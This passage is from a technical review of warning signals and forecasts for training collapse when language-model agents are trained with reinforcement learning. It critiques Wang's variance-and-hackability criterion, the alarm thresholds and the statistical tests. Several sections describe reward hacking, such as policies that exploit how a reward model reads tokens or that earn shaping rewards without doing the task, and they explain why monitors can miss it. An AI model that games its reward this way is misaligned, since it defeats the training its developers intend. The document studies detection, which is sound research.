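The calculation assumes exact averages and a policy that can change the probability of each output separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so reinforcing one behaviour can also change others. Even under these assumptions, the covariance at the start gives only the initial direction of change.

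Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the broader question of which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring those pressures, and reports checks across several training pipelines and models. The main aim is to find out what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause. Wang's claim is about whether an entire run fails, so a researcher testing it with this kind of decomposition would first have to choose a trait that represents failure, such as repeating the same action.

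### Why reward data cannot reveal hackability

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for measuring hackability separately in *STAR-GRPO*. They study policies that exploit how a reward model reads tokens, the units of text a language model processes. A sequence of tokens can score highly even though the same answer scores poorly after being converted to ordinary text and back. They call the score after conversion the canonical reward.

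They prove that any distribution of observed rewards could come from either a clean model or an attacked one, and that the canonical reward in the attacked model could be lower by any chosen amount. Nothing calculated only from the observed rewards, including their average, variance and full distribution, can therefore reliably separate the two cases. A second score for the same rollout can help only if the exploit affects the two scores differently. If it raises both by the same amount, comparing them won't expose the exploit.

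All-fail groups have a similar problem. The prediction reward may favour predictable actions, but every rollout has failed, so the group contains no evidence about whether those actions help or hurt. An operator could look for that evidence in groups with some successes, but there is less of it as all-fail groups make up more of the batch.

Exploits also distort the advantages of the other rollouts in their group. Suppose a group contains four legitimate successes with rewards of 1 and four exploits with rewards of 1.2. Normalizing by the standard deviation gives each legitimate success an advantage of −1 and each exploit +1. Tian and colleagues point out that reducing an exploit's advantage afterwards doesn't correct the others, because the exploit's reward has already shifted the group's mean and standard deviation.

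### The random-reward run

Wang's main evidence that hackability matters is a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, in which Wang replaced the prediction scores with random ones that had the same variance at each step. Standard-deviation normalization could still turn differences between the scores into large advantages, but the policy had no way to increase the reward.

The policy averaged 23.4% success over its last six checks, 26 points below its baseline, and showed none of the early gains seen with the original prediction reward. However, its success rate never got stuck at zero during the 150 training steps.

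Before the run finished, Wang registered a prediction that it would collapse without any early gains. The run made no early gains, but it did not collapse. Wang then added hackability to the criterion, so the two-factor claim began as an explanation for a partly failed prediction. None of the registered predictions printed in Wang's paper tests the two-factor claim on another kind of reward.

The covariance calculation may explain the result. A random reward is uncorrelated with any trait on average, but small correlations will occur by chance in each group. With 200 independent values, a typical chance correlation is about 0.07 in either direction. Over 100 updates, pushes in random directions would add up to roughly 0.07 × √100 = 0.7, while a reward with a steady correlation of 0.5 would add up to 50. Random rewards could therefore disrupt training without steadily pushing the policy into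 a fixed routine.

This estimate is rough because steps from the same episode aren't independent. It also doesn't explain why the random reward did so much damage.

The random-reward policy clearly didn't collapse, since its 23.4% is far above Wang's collapse threshold of 6.5%. How much the random reward reduced performance is less certain. The three baseline runs averaged 49.5%, 39.1% and 51.6% over their last six checks, so the gap could be anywhere from 16 to 28 points. Wang also didn't test the random-reward policy on 140 games, and those larger tests changed the results of some other runs by up to 14 points.

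The run also tests whether the policy can control its reward, which differs slightly from hackability. The policy can control a reward for completing the task, but only by behaving as intended. A random reward differs from Wang's prediction reward because the policy can't raise it and because it doesn't favour predictable behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show whether control alone is enough to cause a collapse, or whether the reward must also favour behaviour that harms the task.

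### Rewards with both factors that did not cause collapse

Wang's experiments with other rewards provide a harder test. In the table, a reward counts as hackable if the policy can raise it without completing more tasks. These are yes-or-no judgments because Wang doesn't measure hackability on a scale. All the runs used std normalization and a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Reward added to the task reward | Kept varying within groups? | Hackable? | Last six checks | 140 games | Outcome |
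|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction score | Yes, until collapse | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% | Collapse |
| Random score | Yes | No | 23.4% | – | Drag |
| Improvement in prediction accuracy | Yes | Yes | 28.1% | 32.1% | Drag |
| Recall of earlier observations | Yes | Yes | 44.3% | 44.3% | No clear harm |
| Reported confidence | No | Yes | 49.5% | 38.6% | No collapse, possible drag |
| None (baseline) | – | – | 49.5% | 42.9% | Healthy |

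The reward for improving accuracy is the hardest case for the two-factor claim to explain. It gives the policy points when the prediction score rises but has no penalty when the score falls. A policy could therefore alternate between wrong and right predictions and gain up to 0.1 at each rise. Over a 50-step episode, this would total about 2.5 points, compared with a maximum of 0.1 for the original prediction reward. If hackability means how much reward the policy can gain without doing the task, this reward is much more hackable than the one that caused collapse.

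The policy collected only part of that potential reward. At step 150, the average amount collected would have come to about 0.5 points over a full episode. In a second run with a different seed, the policy averaged 34.4% over its last six checks, compared with 39.1% for the matching baseline, and neither run collapsed.

A policy could earn the recall reward by remembering observations without using them to complete the task, but the 140-game test showed no harm. In a separate test on 134 unfamiliar games, the success rate was 33.6%, compared with a baseline average of 41.9%. This may indicate some harm, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

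Wang suggests that a collapse may also require some degenerate behaviour that maximizes the reward with no downside, such as a loop in which every prediction is correct. This could explain why the reward for improvement did less damage. That reward is zero once every prediction is correct, so the policy can get more only if its accuracy first falls and then rises. The original reward is also zero in a perfectly predictable loop, but it penalizes drops in accuracy, which discourages the policy from leaving the loop. Wang hasn't tested this explanation. If it is right, two rewards with similar variance and hackability could still lead to different outcomes.

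### Necessary but not sufficient?

Wang concludes that variance and hackability were both necessary for every observed collapse caused by a shaping reward, but were not sufficient to cause one. The evidence that they were not sufficient is much stronger, because the two accuracy-improvement runs and the recall run had both factors and did not collapse.

The evidence that both factors are necessary for collapse comes from only two of Wang's runs, one with a varying reward that the policy couldn't control and one with a controllable reward that soon stopped varying. The eleven collapses at a fixed coefficient don't show what happens when one factor is missing, because all eleven runs used the same kind of prediction reward, which had both factors by design.

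A single random-reward run can establish little. If the eleven collapsed runs and the random-reward run all had the same chance of collapsing, and exactly one survived, there would be a 1-in-12 chance that the survivor was the random-reward run. If a reward made 95% of runs collapse, a single run would still survive 5% of the time. Ruling out a collapse rate above 50% at the 95% confidence level would take five random-reward runs, all of which would have to survive.

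The eleven collapses also make a forecast based on both factors look more accurate than it is. Of the fourteen runs that used a varying, hackable reward with ordinary std normalization on ALFWorld or WebShop, eleven collapsed. But those runs tested only three kinds of reward, and only one kind caused collapse. The count by kind of reward would matter more to an operator choosing a new reward, because repeated runs with the same reward provide little evidence about other rewards.

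Another difficulty is that measuring only task success can miss damage to the model. Wang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hidden-rule puzzles in two runs with the prediction reward and std normalization, but doesn't count either run as a collapse. Without the prediction reward, the model performed close to chance, so it had almost no task success to lose. In one run, prediction accuracy reached 0.99 within about 20 steps, while a score for the model's knowledge of the puzzle fell from 0.51 to 0.24. In the other, Wang gave more weight to task-relevant predictions, and the score stayed at 0.49.

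A graded experiment could test the two-factor claim more directly by mixing the prediction reward with random noise in several proportions, keeping the total variance constant, and training several seeds at each level. If hackability matters as Wang proposes, collapses should become more common as the controllable share of the reward increases. It could also show whether there is a threshold. Wang describes the relationship as "variance × hackability" in the record of predictions, but the existing runs can't show that the factors multiply, because hackability has no numerical scale.

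### When variance comes from luck

Ordinary task rewards can also vary for reasons the policy can't control. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter agent in a simulated office where tools sometimes failed and the grader sometimes rejected correct work. When each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, about three quarters of episodes contained at least one fault. The agent could therefore make similar decisions in two rollouts and receive different rewards.

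Sakib defines the luck share as the part of the reward variance explained by these external events:

luck share = variance explained by external events / total reward variance

To estimate the luck share, Sakib fixes a task and a policy, creates eight schedules of possible faults, and samples eight rollouts under each. If the average reward differs greatly between schedules, the luck share is high. The remaining variance isn't purely skill, because two policies may cope differently with the same fault. With sixteen tasks, the method requires 1,024 episodes for each checkpoint, far more than logging reward variance during normal training would require. The estimate also averages about 0.03 when the true share is zero.

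Grading errors show how the luck share can change as a policy improves. Suppose the policy truly succeeds with probability s, and the grader rejects a correct result with probability q. Sakib's definition then gives:

luck share = sq / (1 − s(1 − q))

If the grader rejects 10% of correct results at random, its errors account for about 2% of the reward variance when the policy succeeds 20% of the time, 9% when it succeeds 50% of the time, and 47% when it succeeds 90% of the time. A capable policy can therefore appear to have a useful training signal when almost half of the variance comes from grading errors.

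With std normalization, these errors can produce large updates. In a group of eight correct rollouts, a 10% error rate produces unequal rewards 57% of the time. If the grader rejects one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35, so the update discourages a correct answer.

Sakib removed luck from differences in reward by giving every rollout in a group the same schedule of faults, but this doesn't always make the updates more reliable. In a simple example with two actions, sharing the grading errors reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient. A shared error can remove the signal from an entire group, while separate errors affect only some of its rollouts.

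The results were better in the simulated office. Sharing the schedule reduced gradient variance at all eight checkpoints Sakib measured, by 21–30% for grading errors and 40–63% for tool faults. Agents trained with shared tool faults also had a final success rate 5.1 percentage points higher on average, with a gain for all three seeds. However, the experiment missed both of its main registered targets for learning, so lower gradient variance didn't clearly improve learning overall.

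The luck share also suggests a simpler interpretation of Wang's random-reward run. A forecast could count only the variance that the policy can influence, without treating hackability as a separate factor. The random reward would add none, so the forecast would correctly predict no collapse, although it would miss the drag. Hackability would be useful as a second factor only if it could distinguish between rewards that the policy can influence. Wang's yes-or-no classification can't, because it groups the prediction reward, which caused collapse, with the improvement and recall rewards, which didn't.

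## Warning signals read during training

Because the luck share takes a lot of resources to measure, most operators would have to rely on metrics that the trainer can log with little overhead, such as reward spread, entropy and episode length. A change in one of these metrics is a useful warning only if it appears early enough for the operator to act and rarely appears in healthy runs.

### Reward spread and entropy in RAGEN

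In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues tracked the standard deviation of rewards within groups and the policy's entropy as possible early warnings. On three small games, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with eight prompts per step and sixteen rollouts per prompt, and they evaluated it on 256 fixed prompts per game. They give these dates for PPO, though they don't say which algorithm the gradient dates refer to:

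| Task | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

FrozenLake is the best case for the warning signal, which gave 50 steps of notice. But the policy was close to optimal when the spread of rewards fell, and a policy that reliably solves its task also produces similar rewards. An operator looking at step 40 could reasonably have concluded that training had succeeded.

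In Bandit, the average reward kept rising for about 50 steps after the spread reached its lowest point, so stopping the run there would have lost that improvement. In Sokoban, the spread was no use as an early warning because it fell together with the reward. The gradient spikes came too late to help in any of the three tasks, and Wang and colleagues regard them as a sign that recovery has become unlikely.

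Entropy is harder to use as a warning signal because the paper doesn't report when it changed during training. It declined smoothly in the stable GRPO run on FrozenLake, but rose quickly or moved erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. A steady decline was therefore a healthy sign in these runs, although Aphale and Liu associate low entropy with later failure.

The choice of algorithm also affects when a warning is needed. PPO stayed stable longer than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random slips in FrozenLake make it hard for PPO's critic to predict the reward. On WebShop, where they used a 3-billion-parameter model, both algorithms succeeded. All the warnings with reported timing come from runs that collapsed, so we can't tell from them how often the same change occurs in a healthy run.

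An experiment that removed low-spread prompts gives better evidence that low spread contributes to the failure. PPO training on FrozenLake stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100 when it used only the 75% of prompts with the highest reward spread. Keeping only the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. The filter also changes the difficulty of the training prompts and the amount of data in each update, so low spread may not be the only cause.

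### The share of groups without any spread

In their study of length penalties, Lee and colleagues logged the share of groups whose rewards had zero standard deviation. This share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, but in collapsing runs it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

The lead time is uncertain because the researchers tested accuracy only every 200 steps. If accuracy is normal at step 400 and low at step 600, the fall could have begun at any point between them, so a warning at step 400 could have come almost 200 steps early or only a few. It's also unclear how many runs support the 0.5 threshold. The paper describes eleven reward configurations, but its counts of collapsed and stable results add up to fourteen, and it doesn't list when each run crossed the threshold.

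A simpler signal was available in the same experiments. These are the five runs that varied the penalty on wrong answers, β:

| Run | Accuracy at step 400 | Average tokens at step 400 | First test marked as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first run | 88.6% | 4,678 | None |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8% | 3,874 | Step 1,000 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0% | 3,366 | Step 800 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8% | 2,879 | Step 600 |
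| β = 0, second run | 87.8% | 2,778 | Step 600 |

At step 400, accuracy barely indicates which runs will fail. Average answer length puts the runs in the right order, and the two that collapsed first had the shortest answers. But this pattern comes from only five runs and is easy to find in hindsight. A fixed length limit would also raise false alarms, since the first run was down to 2,977 tokens at step 800 and still scored 87.0%. How fast answers shorten seems more informative than their length. The zero-variance share would be worth adding only if it improved a forecast that already uses length, which Lee and colleagues don't test.

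Such a high share is also surprising given their reward function. Two wrong answers, or two correct ones, get the same reward only if their reasoning has the same number of tokens, so sixteen answers should almost never tie. The policy may have started to leave the reasoning section empty, which would explain the ties because the length term counts only the tokens in that section.

The paper's definition of collapse fits this explanation. It requires an average of fewer than about 500 reasoning tokens, yet the run with β = 0.01 was still producing 1,598 tokens in total when the researchers marked it as collapsed. If they applied the definition as written, most of the output was outside the reasoning section. The zero-variance alarm would then be detecting the shortening itself rather than something that precedes it.

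The threshold also depends on group size. With a pass/fail reward and a success rate of 90%, all the rewards agree in 19% of groups of sixteen, 43% of groups of eight and 66% of groups of four. An alarm set at 50% would therefore go off for this successful policy with groups of four but not with groups of sixteen. He and colleagues found that rewards agreed in 28% to 45% of groups on average under ordinary GRPO, so many ordinary runs would also exceed 35%, the upper limit for stable runs here.

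### Comparing a run with a fitted curve

Instead of setting a fixed threshold, Ghosh and colleagues compare each run with the course that their simplified model of training predicts. In that model, the average reward at step t follows:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau and ω sets the speed. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Twelve runs on school mathematics covered three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, groups of four and sixteen, and two random seeds. Once the seeds were averaged, the curve accounted for at least 91% of the variation in training reward. The curve was fitted to completed runs, so this doesn't show that the first part of a run can predict the rest.

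They use four comparisons to look for trouble:

| What they log | Healthy pattern | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and held-out reward | Both approach their plateaus at the same rate | Held-out reward lags |
| Within-group reward variance and the share of all-equal groups | Variance stays flat and the share stays near zero | Variance falls and the share climbs |
| Entropy and distance from the reference model | Entropy stays stable as the distance grows | Entropy falls as the distance grows |
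| Gradient size and the largest ratio of new to old probabilities | Both stay bounded | Either one grows rapidly or spikes |

None of the twelve runs became unstable. Gradients stayed bounded, and the largest probability ratios settled between about 2.3 and 2.9. But entropy fell and the distance from the reference model grew in every run, and the share of all-equal groups rose during training, most clearly in the 7-billion-parameter model. Lead time could not be measured because no run collapsed. The runs are more useful as evidence about false alarms, since several supposed warning signs were common in stable training.

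Expecting reward variance to stay flat is also unrealistic for this task. The reward is pass/fail, so as the success rate on a prompt rises from 50% to 90%, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and more groups have identical rewards. A rising success rate alone can therefore trigger the second warning in the table.

Ghosh and colleagues also test whether the variance curves for groups of four and sixteen coincide when each is divided by its group size. If the variance doesn't depend on group size, as their model assumes, this division makes the curves differ by a factor of four, so a gap between them doesn't show that the model has failed.

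The researchers interpret a lag in held-out reward as reward hacking, and they find one in two of the three models with groups of four. But the held-out reward applies the same kind of check to new problems, so a lag could instead mean that the policy is memorizing its training problems. The evidence for a lag is also weak, because they tested held-out problems only every 100 steps, and the fitted curve explained just 55% to 69% of the variation in held-out reward in those runs.

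The suggestion to watch when entropy falls is more promising. A fall while the reward is still rising is more worrying than one after the reward has levelled off, because the policy may be losing alternatives it still needs. The later fall may simply mean that the policy has settled on good answers. None of the twelve runs collapsed, so we can't confirm from them that the timing predicts failure.

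The model does make one prediction that an operator could check early. If the policy that generates rollouts is too far behind the policy being trained, the average reward should start to oscillate. The predicted limit on the number of steps between refreshes is:

(1 − μ) / (Kη)

Here μ is the optimizer's momentum, η is the learning rate, and K comes from the speed of early learning. In a simulation with eight possible answers, μ = 0.8, η = 0.3 and K = 0.12 give a delay limit of about 5.6 steps. Oscillations appeared as the delay grew, and the limit was most accurate at low learning rates. The language-model runs stayed well below the limit, so they don't test the prediction.

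### The Dark Room rule

Wang tested an alarm on runs that the thresholds hadn't been fitted to, which none of the previous studies did. The rule gives a warning when all of these conditions have been met:

1. Entropy has declined.
2. Prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95.
3. Average episode length has reached at least 0.95 of the maximum, or 47.5 steps out of 50 on ALFWorld.

The rule checks the run's history because the conditions arise at different times. It combines them because entropy alone gave false alarms. Entropy dropped to 0.095 in the mean-only run that matched its baseline. In another healthy run, which included an extra supervised exercise, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

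Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, one at each of the three model sizes and one that slowly reduced the prediction reward. The rule was then scored once on fourteen other runs. It detected all three collapses among them:

| Collapsed run | Warning before the collapse date |
|---|---|
| Groups of eight | 73 steps |
| Prediction coefficient of 0.01 | 53 steps |
| Groups of sixteen | 13 steps |

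These lead times are measured back from the step Wang counts as the collapse, when success settles at or below 6.5%. With groups of eight, the warning came at about step 57. The decline starts before the collapse, so there is less time than this lead to save the run. Wang says the combination of signs appeared 15 to 30 steps before the decline began, but doesn't give this figure separately for the three held-out collapses. Nobody has tested whether changing the reward or the normalization when the warning appears would prevent the collapse.

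The rule raised an alarm on one of the eleven healthy runs, the one that rewarded reported confidence. That run fell below its baseline on the larger test, so the alarm may have been partly right, and Wang counts it as at most one false alarm.

Some of the healthy runs were weak tests of the alarm. Wang had already used two of them in deciding to combine the conditions. In three others, the two baselines and the mean-only run without a prediction reward, the model apparently wasn't asked for predictions, so these runs couldn't have met the accuracy condition. Wang also mistakenly left one healthy run out of the evaluation, but its prediction accuracy was too low to trigger the alarm.

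Wang never scored the rule on five further collapses that finished after the evaluation date, including both WebShop collapses and the one with GiGPO. Applying the unchanged rule to those logs would take little effort and would show whether it works beyond the three original detections, which are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

The length condition has a different problem, because episode length is closely tied to success. In Wang's REINFORCE++ run with the prediction reward, episodes averaged 33.7 steps at the end, and about 48% of test episodes succeeded. If failures last all 50 steps, successes must average about 16. If successes keep that length, an overall average of 47.5 steps means a success rate of about 7%, barely above Wang's collapse threshold.

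The 73-step lead probably depends on counting conditions met earlier in the run, because the rule would rarely warn that early if all three conditions had to hold at once. Most episodes fail at the start of training, so many healthy runs may meet the length condition then. In that case, the warning would depend mainly on prediction accuracy. Wang doesn't publish when each condition was met, which would settle the question.

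Wang describes the rule as built on the variance criterion, but none of its conditions measures reward variance. They detect a policy that has become less varied, more predictable and slow to finish. The rule's three successes are therefore evidence that these behaviours predict collapse, not that reward variance does. The rule also needs a measure of prediction accuracy, so an operator using another shaping reward would have to replace that condition and find a new threshold.

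### Measuring the shaping reward's share of the spread

A direct test of the variance criterion would measure how much of the spread within each group comes from the shaping reward. Wang's trainer could have logged this share, because the terms enter the reward separately, but it didn't. Wang doesn't specify a formula. A natural choice is:

share of a term = Cov(term, total reward) / Var(total reward)

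The trainer would compute the covariance and variance over the values it normalizes together, which in Wang's GRPO runs are individual steps. The shares add up to 100% because the total reward is the sum of its terms.

Suppose again that four rollouts earn prediction rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, that success earns 10 and that an invalid action costs 0.1. Treating each rollout as one value gives these shares:

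| What happens in the group | Task success | Prediction reward | Invalid-action penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fail without invalid actions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All four fail, and the worst predictor makes one invalid action | 0% | 32% | 68% |
| All four fail, and the best predictor makes one invalid action | 0% | −29% | 129% |
| The worst predictor completes the task | 100.4% | −0.4% | 0% |

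A negative share means the term works against the overall ranking. In the third group, the penalty gives the best predictor the lowest total reward, so the update discourages its behaviour.

A batch's share depends heavily on how the operator averages over groups. Suppose six groups are like the first row and two are like the last. The average share of the prediction reward is about 75%. But if the operator sums the covariances and variances over all eight groups before dividing, the share is close to zero, because the two successes account for almost all of the variance. The average of the group shares is the better guide under std normalization, which gives groups similar weight, while the share calculated from the sums is more appropriate under mean-only normalization. Groups with no spread have no defined share and need a separate count.

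This monitor would require no extra rollouts. If the variance criterion is right, the prediction reward's share should be high before performance declines in runs that collapse, and lower in matched runs that stay healthy. The share may fall again after the collapse, when every prediction is correct, so an operator would need to check its history as well as its latest value.

A reward term's high share of the spread would not be enough to predict collapse. In a group where every attempt fails, Wang's random reward could supply nearly all of the spread without causing collapse, so the operator would still have to judge whether the policy can exploit the dominant term.

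### Alarms for shrinking and growing spread

Practitioners disagree about which change in reward spread should trigger an alarm. One guide warns when the spread shrinks, while one monitoring tool warns when it triples. The two alarms can indicate different failures.

A shrinking spread of rewards within groups may mean that the policy has stalled, mastered the task, or found an exploit that earns the same reward on every attempt. Logging all-fail and all-succeed groups separately identifies a stall, but distinguishing mastery from an exploit requires checking the answers separately.

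A growing spread in rewards can reveal a rare exploit that earns an unusually high reward. Suppose a policy succeeds on 30% of attempts at a prompt, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.46. If 2% of the attempts turn from failures into exploits that earn 10, it rises to 1.43, so the increase would be visible while the exploit was still rare. A fault in the scorer that occasionally produces huge rewards would have the same effect.

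The threefold alarm is much less useful with a pass/fail reward. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so it can't triple if it starts above 0.167, as it does when the initial success rate on the prompt is between about 3% and 97%. Even when it can triple, the cause may be real improvement. For example, an increase in the success rate from 2% to 23% raises the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.42. An exploit that earns the same reward as a legitimate success might never trigger the alarm.

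A single threshold on the standard deviation can't catch both failures, because a value that is safe for one may be dangerous for the other. The same run can pass through both. In the example with an exploit worth 10, the standard deviation rises to nearly 5 when half of the attempts are exploits, then falls to zero once all of them are. An operator would need separate lower and upper limits, and would also have to choose a baseline. As an exploit slowly becomes more common, the standard deviation could reach three times its initial value without ever reaching three times its average over the last few steps.

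## How the predictors are tested

A badly designed test can make an alarm look accurate even if it would be useless to an operator. For example, an alarm that goes off in every run catches every collapse, and one that goes off only once success has reached zero never raises a false alarm.

A sound test of a warning rule has five steps:

1. Define the failure and its date without using the predictor. If low entropy is part of the definition of collapse, an entropy alarm will succeed automatically.
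2. Choose the signals and thresholds on one set of runs, including some healthy ones.
3. Apply the unchanged rule once to other runs.
4. Count each run once. A 150-step run with a check every five steps gives 30 measurements of success, but it is still only one example of a collapse or of a healthy run.
5. Compare the rule with random alarms and with simple forecasts.

A rule that passes this test can forecast failure, but it may not measure the cause. For example, episodes may get longer because the policy is failing, in which case shortening them wouldn't fix the policy. Finding the cause requires an intervention, such as Wang's switch to mean-only normalization, which changed one setting and prevented the collapse. That result is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't show which signal an operator should watch during a run. An explanation of past runs is weaker evidence than a successful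 forecast or an intervention, especially if the researcher revised the explanation as the results came in, as Wang did with the variance criterion.

### Scoring an alarm by when it goes off

Common measures of accuracy ignore when an alarm is raised. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how misleading this can be for a failure within a single response, where a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another language model marked where each loop began, and the researchers checked its labels in the test data by hand.

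Most of the monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations at every token. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on separate validation responses so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm, then kept it fixed for the test.

Almost every monitor did well on AUROC, which here is the probability that a failing response gets a higher score than a healthy one. In one model, the probes scored above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before a loop as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it can't give any warning.

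On two of the three models, the probes usually raised their first alarm before the loop began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, the first alarm usually came too late.

The same scoring works for training runs, with runs in place of responses and training steps in place of tokens. The tester would report the share of failing runs with an alarm, the share of those alarms that came before the failure, the median lead, and the share of healthy runs with an alarm. Wang's alarm went off before all three collapses, with a median lead of 53 steps, and in one of eleven healthy runs.

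De Negri and colleagues compare each monitor with random alarms, because even a random alarm will often precede a failure that starts late. For example, Wang's run with groups of eight collapsed at step 130 of 150. An alarm at a random step would precede that collapse 87% of the time, by about 65 steps on average, so the actual lead of 73 steps is unremarkable by itself. A long lead is useful only if the alarm rarely goes off in healthy runs.

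Setting a false-alarm limit in advance is harder for training runs than for responses, because runs are expensive. With a 5% limit, a calibration set needs at least twenty healthy runs to allow even one false alarm. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and no healthy ones, so the thresholds weren't based on a chosen false-alarm rate.

### What three detections can show

If an alarm catches each collapse with probability d, it catches three out of three with probability d³. This probability is 2.5% when d = 0.29, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%. The interval for the false-alarm rate depends on which healthy runs count as a fair test:

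| Healthy runs counted | False alarms | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 1 | 9% | 0.2% to 41% |
| Without the two that helped shape the rule | 1 | 11% | 0.3% to 48% |
| Also without the three that apparently made no predictions | 1 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |

An operator also needs to know how likely an alarm is to be correct, which depends on how common collapse is. Suppose 110 runs include 11 collapses, and the estimates from all the healthy runs are exactly right. The alarm goes off in all 11 collapsing runs and in 9 of the 99 healthy ones, so 11 of the 20 alarms, or 55%, are correct. The percentage changes a lot with the collapse rate:

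| Share of runs that collapse | Correct alarms, using the estimates | Correct alarms, with 29% detection and 41% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 55% | 7% |
| 21%, as in Wang's test | 75% | 16% |
| 50% | 92% | 41% |

The last column is a pessimistic case because it combines the worst ends of both intervals. Even with the point estimates, an operator whose runs rarely collapse should expect most alarms to be false.

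The alarm appears to be better than chance. It went off in four of the fourteen test runs, including all three that collapsed. Four alarms assigned at random would include all three collapses only about 1% of the time.

A simple forecast does as well as the alarm. All four runs that Wang used to set the thresholds combined the original prediction reward with std normalization, and all four collapsed. An operator could have concluded that any run with this combination would collapse. That forecast, made before training began, would have been right for thirteen of the fourteen test runs. It would have missed only the run that removed all-fail groups from the update, which had the combination but stayed healthy. The alarm was also right for thirteen, but it needed data from the runs themselves. It might still be useful for a new kind of reward, but this test can't show that. A stronger test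 would use runs with the same settings, only some of which collapse.

More runs would also narrow the intervals. If the alarm detected all five later collapses that Wang did not score, the lower limit on its detection rate would rise from 29% to 63%. Raising that limit to 80% would take 17 detections in total without a miss, and showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take 72 healthy runs without an alarm. These calculations treat the runs as independent, but the three collapses Wang scored shared a model, a task and a reward, so they provide less information than three unrelated ones.

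### The registered predictions

Wang published digests of the predictions, which are 64-character fingerprints that change if even one letter of a prediction changes. The digests rule out later editing, but they don't prove that each prediction was made before its run began.

This gap could matter for a run that collapsed early. A run took about 18 to 24 hours, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model had reached zero success by step 30 of 150, so a prediction registered late in that run could have come after the collapse. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require comparing the date of each digest with the start of its run.

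The paper lists 21 predictions with their outcomes, and the full registry has 25 entries. By Wang's own labels, 13 of the 21 were correct, 5 were partly correct, and 3 were false or rested on a false assumption. One of the 13 would have been hard to get wrong, because it set out how to interpret either of two opposite results.

Several successes concerned changes to the original prediction reward. Wang correctly predicted that mean-only normalization would prevent the collapse, that removing all-fail groups would too, and that a collapsed policy wouldn't recover after a switch to mean-only normalization. These results support the proposed mechanism. But they say less about how well the criterion would judge an unfamiliar reward, which is what an operator would need it for. Four predictions tested that more directly:

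| New reward | Expected behaviour of the reward | Did it behave that way? | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | Quickly becomes constant | Yes | Harmless | No collapse, possible drag |
| Recall of earlier observations | Quickly becomes constant | No | Harmless | No clear harm |
| Improvement in prediction accuracy | Stops varying once predictions are perfect | Accuracy never got that far | Safe | Drag |
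| Random score | Keeps varying | Yes | Collapse | Drag |

Reported confidence was the only case in which both the reasoning and the expected effect were broadly right. The prediction for recall came true, but the reasoning behind it was wrong. If Wang had judged the predictions only by their outcomes, the recall result would have looked like a success for the criterion.

Predictions about when collapse would occur had mixed results. Wang correctly predicted that groups of eight would delay it, but wrongly expected groups of sixteen to delay it further. The best-known failed prediction was that smaller models would collapse earlier. The 8-billion-parameter model reached zero success at step 65, while the 4-billion-parameter model did so at step 85.

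That failure became less clear when Wang ran the 4-billion-parameter model with a second random seed. The reported dates imply that this run first reached zero at step 55. If it replaced the first run, the order would be 30, 55 and 65, as predicted. The difference between the two seeds was therefore larger than the difference between the two model sizes. The results neither establish nor refute the original order, and they give little support to the explanation Wang adopted in its place.

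### Forecasting runs from many projects

Wang tested the alarm only on runs from the same study. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 public training runs from many projects and tested how well forecasters could predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. The forecasters included conventional methods that extrapolate the curve and language models, which were also given the run's settings, a description and parts of the code.

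They score each forecast against the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative value means that repeating the last value would have been better. One test set contained 150 reinforcement-learning runs from more than twenty projects. The researchers left out 17 of them because the curve never moved after the observed part, which makes the ratio undefined. Most of the remaining curves tracked reward:

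| Forecaster | Skill on loss curves | Skill on reinforcement-learning curves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates curves | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | −0.15 |

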